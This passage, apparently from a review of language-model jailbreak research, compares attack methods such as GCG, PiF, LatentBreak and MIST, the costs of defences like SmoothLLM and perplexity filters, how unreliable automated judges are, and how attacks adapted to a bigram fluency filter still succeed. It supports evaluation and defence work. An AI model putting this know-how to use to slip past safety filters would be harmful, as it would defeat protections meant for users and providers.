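Defences that alter the prompt may make the model answer a harmless question badly, which is harder to notice than a refusal. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, SmoothLLM lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a set of questions about everyday physical situations from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Hardened models can also become too cautious, as Vega and colleagues found with a version of Zephyr.

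The amount of computation these defences need differs by orders of magnitude. A perplexity filter needs one pass of a language model over the prompt, and the model can be small. Erase-and-check needs up to 21 runs of its safety filter to cover a 20-token suffix, although the filter can be much smaller than the chat model. SmoothLLM generates a full reply to each copy of the prompt. DR-Smoothing took 7.7 seconds with ten copies and 1.6 seconds with two, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single query. Against GCG on Llama 2, two copies were nearly as effective as ten, with attack success rates of at most 1.0% and 0.8% respectively. CluCERT made 1,000 variants of every text in its tests, which would be impractical for a chat service that had to generate a reply to each.

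A guard model that screens prompts can reject an attack before the chat model runs. One that screens replies can act only after the chat model has generated some text, so a service that streams replies must either delay the text or risk showing part of a harmful answer before the guard stops it.

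## What each method preserves and how far the success rates compare

The methods change different parts of a prompt, and their papers measure success differently. The table compares what each of the main jailbreak methods changes, what it preserves, and how its paper checked that the prompt kept its original intent.

| Method | Unit changed | Source of candidates | Place of the change | Access needed | Meaning and word order | Check on intent |
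|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token | Whole vocabulary, ranked by gradients | Suffix after the request | Weights of a source model | Request intact | Target opening repeats the request |
| PiF | Token | Masked model, usually BERT | Inside the request | A source model and the target's replies | Order kept, meaning often damaged | Similarity to the previous version |
| LatentBreak | Word | Chat model or masked model | Inside the request | Target's internal values | Order mostly kept, meaning roughly kept | A model compares each version with the original |
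| MIST | Word | WordNet synonyms | Inside the request | Target's replies | Order kept, some words take the wrong sense | Similarity to the original, with no minimum |
| CCJA | Tokens of a passage | BERT's output layer | Before the request | Target's weights | Request intact | None beyond leaving the request alone |
| DiffusionAttacker | Whole request | Diffusion model trained on paraphrases | Replaces the request | Target's weights | Order not kept, meaning only loosely constrained | Similarity that ignores word order |
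| Inpainting | Whole prompt | Diffusion language model | Replaces the request | None to build prompts, replies to test them | Neither kept by design | None on the prompt |
| AdvTok | Division into tokens | Other splits of the same text | Whole request | Output probabilities and control of the tokens | Text identical | None needed for the text |

A model can give an irrelevant answer even when the attack leaves the request intact. GCG suffixes, for example, led two Qwen models to write about unrelated topics. Methods that reword the request may also change its meaning. The papers on PiF, LatentBreak, MIST and Inpainting report no human ratings of whether their prompts kept the original intent, so the evidence on this comes from automated checks.

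### Three checks that can disagree

Researchers use three kinds of check to test whether an edited prompt preserves the original request. The first compares sentence embeddings of the original and edited prompts. The second uses a language model to judge whether the two prompts have the same goal. The third tests whether the target model's reply answers the original request.

Suppose the original prompt is "How do I bake a cake?" and a modified prompt passes the first check if its similarity to the original is at least 0.9. The scores and replies below are invented.

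| Edited prompt | Similarity | Same goal, according to a model | Target's reply | Answers the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I ice a cake? | 0.93 | no | How to spread icing | no |
| What are the oven steps for turning batter into sponge? | 0.55 | yes | Baking instructions | yes |
| How do I prepare a cake? | 0.95 | yes | How to slice and serve a bought cake | no |
| What can I make with butter, sugar and eggs? | 0.48 | no | A sponge recipe | yes |

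The question about icing passes the similarity check because it shares most of its words with the original, and a faithful paraphrase fails because it doesn't. The model that compares goals classifies both correctly, but it can't predict that the target will interpret "prepare" differently. Only the third check measures what the attacker obtains, but it doesn't measure whether the prompt kept its meaning. The last prompt passes it even though that prompt doesn't ask how to bake anything.

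Researchers therefore need the third check to show that an attack obtains harmful answers. They need both the second and third checks to show that a model refuses one wording of a request but answers another with the same meaning.

PiF applies its threshold of 0.9 only between successive versions, so the text can drift further from the original with each replacement. If the score is a cosine, as is usual for sentence embeddings, 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Two replacements could each pass and leave a similarity to the original of only 0.62, and a third could lower it to 0.22. Most sequences of edits will drift less than this.

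*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) includes the third check in its human labels. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each of 2,000 replies was harmful and whether it was relevant to the request, without knowing which attack or model had produced it. A reply counted as a success only if it was both.

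### Why PiF reports 100% and LatentBreak 10.7%

The published results conflict most sharply for two attacks that replace words or tokens inside a request to a Llama 2 chat model. PiF reports success on 100% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter version, while LatentBreak reports success on only 10.7% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter version, even though it has access to the target model's internal values.

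| Difference | PiF | LatentBreak | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion | No, PiF also reports 100% on the smaller model |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | HarmBench classifier | Partly |
| Requests | 520 from AdvBench | 159 from HarmBench | Unlikely, LatentBreak scored 6% on AdvBench requests |
| Attempts | Up to 20 | Up to 30 | No, PiF reports 72.7% with one query |
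| Limit on edits | Similarity to the previous version | Same goal as the original | Possibly, but untested |
| Other prompt content | Printed examples add text around the request | Printed examples contain only the edited request | Possibly, but untested |

Lin and colleagues obtained PiF's result on the smaller model by testing it on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests. The success rates in Lin's later thesis are lower but still several times LatentBreak's.

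The choice of judge probably cannot account for the whole gap, though it is the most obvious explanation. In the test on the smaller model, GPT-3.5 gave PiF's replies a mean harm score of 4.65 out of 5. Even if every other reply scored 4, at least 65 of the 100 must have scored 5, which means full compliance. On the larger model the mean was 3.87, so at least 44% of the replies scored 4 or 5. A stricter judge would lower PiF's success rate to LatentBreak's level only if GPT-3.5 had badly misjudged most of these replies. This is possible, because Lin and colleagues did not compare its scores with human labels.

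Several papers tested PAIR on Llama 2, which helps separate the effect of the judge from other effects. Lin and colleagues' PiF paper reports a success rate of 56.2% on the larger model. Mura and colleagues report 6.9% on the smaller one, and Boreiko and colleagues report 4% on the smaller and 2% on the larger. Both of these papers used the HarmBench classifier. In the PiF paper, PAIR's replies had a mean harm score of 1.52, so at most 13% of them can have scored 5. A change of judge could therefore explain most of the disagreement about PAIR. The same calculation for PiF on the larger model allows up to 72%, which leaves far more of the disagreement about PiF to explain.

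LatentBreak's success rate barely changed when GPT-4 judged the responses, but Mura and colleagues did not score it by refusal phrases, so its rate under the scoring used for PiF is unknown.

LatentBreak rejects any edit that changes the request's goal, whereas PiF can keep an edit that makes the request more innocent and thus easier to answer. The text around the request and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) could also affect the success rates. Mura and colleagues used each model's default system prompt, while Lin and colleagues do not list one among their settings. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model the Llama 2 system prompt because earlier research had found that its safety instructions reduce attack success.

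Running the HarmBench classifier on PiF's saved replies would be an inexpensive way to measure the effect of the judge.

### How judges err

A refusal-phrase rule can count irrelevant replies as successes and compliant replies as refusals. Lin and colleagues used a list that includes "As an", so a full answer containing "As an example" would count as a refusal.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators, who agreed with one another 95% of the time. The refusal-phrase rule agreed with the experts on about 80% of replies, but labeled 23% of the replies they considered non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks. At that error rate, an attack that truly succeeds on 5% of requests would have a measured success rate of about 27%, even with one attempt per request.

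Judges that assess the content of a reply can disagree with each other even more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 replies from HarmBench, each labelled by three people. One was the HarmBench classifier, and the others were small chat models with instructions to act as judges. The share each counted as successes follows from Gao's figures:

| Judge | Replies counted as successes | Share of those that people called harmful | Share of all harmful replies found |
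|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 84% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 89% | 6% |

An attack that produced these replies could have a published success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the instructions for the chat models, so better wording might have helped them. Large commercial judges such as GPT-4o may also do much better.

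Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the third column in the table. This removes the false successes but does not restore the real ones that the judge missed. For that, one must also divide by recall, the last column:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, precision alone would turn 8.4% into 7.9%, while the full correction gives the human figure of 45%.

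A correction based on one set of replies may not fit another. On Gao's replies, the HarmBench classifier wrongly labelled about 16% of the harmless ones as harmful and missed under 3% of the harmful ones. On the 2,000 replies that Boreiko and colleagues labelled, it wrongly labelled only 4% of the harmless ones as harmful and missed 18% of the harmful ones. It was about 90% accurate in both tests, but it would tend to overstate attack success in the first and understate it in the second.

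A judge needs the original request to check reliably whether a reply is relevant, but having the request does not make the judge accurate. The JailbreakBench judge received the request and the reply, yet it missed 42% of the successes in the set that Boreiko and colleagues labelled. The same underlying model missed 6% when its instructions listed types of harmful content and left out the request. With those instructions, its false-positive rate was 10%, compared with 3% for the JailbreakBench version, perhaps partly because it could not reject harmful replies that were off topic.

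The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely a judge is to wrongly count at least one as a success. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 18% in 20 failed attempts, 26% in 30 and 63% in 100. Real errors are probably not fully independent, since replies to the same request resemble each other.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT classifier had scored above 0.5 for harm. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%, although its text gives 22% as the harmless share. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variants of each request, benefited especially from false positives. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four other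 judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

The judges' near-chance accuracy was measured only on replies that one classifier had already flagged. This set left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The result matters most for methods that make very many attempts, such as Inpainting, whose main test also relied on StrongREJECT.

A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. Mura and colleagues repeated their evaluation with three random seeds, found standard deviations of at most 0.3 percentage points, and concluded that the HarmBench classifier was reliable, but such small deviations don't show that its judgements were correct. Combining judges doesn't clearly solve the problem either, since *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* concludes that no strategy, including a majority vote among several judges, clearly matches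 human judgement best.

### What the unmodified request achieves

Some models answer harmful requests without any jailbreak, so a success rate needs a baseline. In tests by Mura and colleagues, GBDA, an older attack that uses gradients to build a suffix, lowered the success rate on Qwen-7B from 43.4% for unmodified requests to 8.2%. On Vicuna-13B, it lowered the rate from 34.0% to 6.3%.

If an attack keeps every success that the unmodified requests would have had, the share of the remaining requests on which it succeeds is

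$$g = \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

where $A$ is the success rate with the attack and $B$ the rate without it. LatentBreak's rates on Vicuna-13B and Phi-3-mini are 74.8% and 61.6%, a difference of 13 percentage points. With baselines of 34.0% and 9.4%, the values of $g$ are 62% and 58%, so the attack is about equally effective on the requests that each model would otherwise have refused. The raw rates mostly reflect how often Vicuna complies anyway.

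Subtracting the baseline success rate from the attack's success rate can still hide losses, because an attack may succeed on some requests while causing others to fail that would have worked unmodified. The clearest reports give both rates and the result for each request. The baseline also needs the same judge and the same number of attempts as the attack. The papers on PiF, LatentBreak and MIST do not report such a comparison.

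Papers also count repeated attempts differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* distinguishes the average success rate over all attempts from the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The average success rate is 10%, but the share of requests with at least one success could range from 10%, if all ten attempts succeed on each of ten requests, to 100%, if one attempt succeeds on every request.

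### A common limit on fluency and computation

Boreiko and colleagues tried to make attacks more comparable by using a threat model, a fixed set of rules for what an attacker may do. The attacker sends one message and cannot alter the system prompt or chat template, or write the start of the reply. The message must also pass the same fluency filter for every target. They count the arithmetic operations each attack uses, so that attacks can be compared at the same amount of computation.

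The filter uses bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, instead of a neural network. From about a trillion tokens of text, the researchers counted how often each token follows each other token, and added one to every count so that no pair had a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens is then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7}$$

Suppose a window contains only "how to bake cakes", each word is one token, and the three pairs of adjacent words have probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.01. The perplexity is the cube root of 10 × 1,000 × 100, which is 100. Replacing "bake" with "violin" creates two pairs that hardly ever occur. If each has a probability of one in ten million, the perplexity rises to 100,000. Replacing "bake" with "make" also creates two new pairs, but both are common in ordinary text, so the perplexity would barely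 change.

The filter rejects a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text stays within. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to this limit and tested them on ten open-weight models with 300 HarmBench requests. PRS is their name for the random search in the Simple Adaptive Attack. BEAST builds a suffix by extending several promising candidates at once. The last column averages their figures for the six Llama models.

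| Attack | No fluency limit, ten models | With the limit, ten models | With the limit, six Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 84% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 13% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 2% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 7% |

The ordinary versions of PRS and GCG almost never pass the filter, yet the adapted versions still outperform the attacks that aim for fluent text from the start. These searches can therefore succeed without producing gibberish, although their ordinary versions usually produce it. The ranking below GCG is less certain. AutoDAN ranks third overall, mainly because of its results on Vicuna, Starling and Gemma 2, but it ranks last on the Llama models.

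Newer models were not always harder to attack. With the limit, PRS succeeded on 63% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 96% to Llama-3.1-8B, although GCG's success rate fell from 24% to 7% between the same two models. Larger models were not consistently harder to attack either, since PRS succeeded on 91% of requests to Llama-2-13B. In the ordinary PRS attack on Llama-2-7B, about half the bigrams never occur in the training text, compared with under 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the newer model's developers may have trained it against gibberish.

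Boreiko and colleagues also compared the filter with two based on the target model's own perplexity, using 50 requests to Llama-2-7B. PRS succeeded on 62% under all three, but adapting to the target's own perplexity took about 4.5 times as much computation. They argue that such filters only appear more secure because attacking them takes so much computation. Still, making attacks require several times more computation benefits a provider, if only temporarily.

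A stricter limit gives more protection but rejects more harmless prompts. Under a limit that 95% of ordinary text meets, PRS rarely exceeded a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Even the looser limit works poorly in some languages because the counts come mainly from English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% of the English originals.

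The study includes no attack that replaces words in the request with synonyms or uses a masked language model. Prompts from such attacks would probably pass the filter, since most of their word pairs are ordinary. But equally fluent prompts can differ in how well they preserve the request's intent. GCG does not change the request, while PAIR may soften it, and under the threat model only the judge accounts for that difference.

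### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence on word substitution comes from open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. LatentBreak's targets range from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-20B. Some GCG studies use smaller models, and Tan and colleagues include one with half a billion parameters. PiF's commercial targets included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced.

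The papers that introduced the methods in the first table tested commercial models from as late as 2025, including GPT-5, which Inpainting targeted. Zheng and colleagues report that MIST succeeded on 79% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 70% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with the Llama models, a later release date did not mean a lower success rate.

Evidence on models from 2026 is mixed and comes from related attacks. *ICO* reports high success rates on models including GPT-5.4, but most of the undefended models in the audit *Breaking the Assumptions* refused every prompt. Neither result shows how well synonyms alone would work on these models.

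Researchers have practical reasons to rely on open-weight models. Schwinn and colleagues excluded commercial models because providers often change or withdraw them without notice, so others can't repeat the experiments. Providers also frequently suspended their accounts for sending harmful requests. Tests on open-weight models avoid both problems, but they usually leave out the filters and account monitoring that a commercial service can add.
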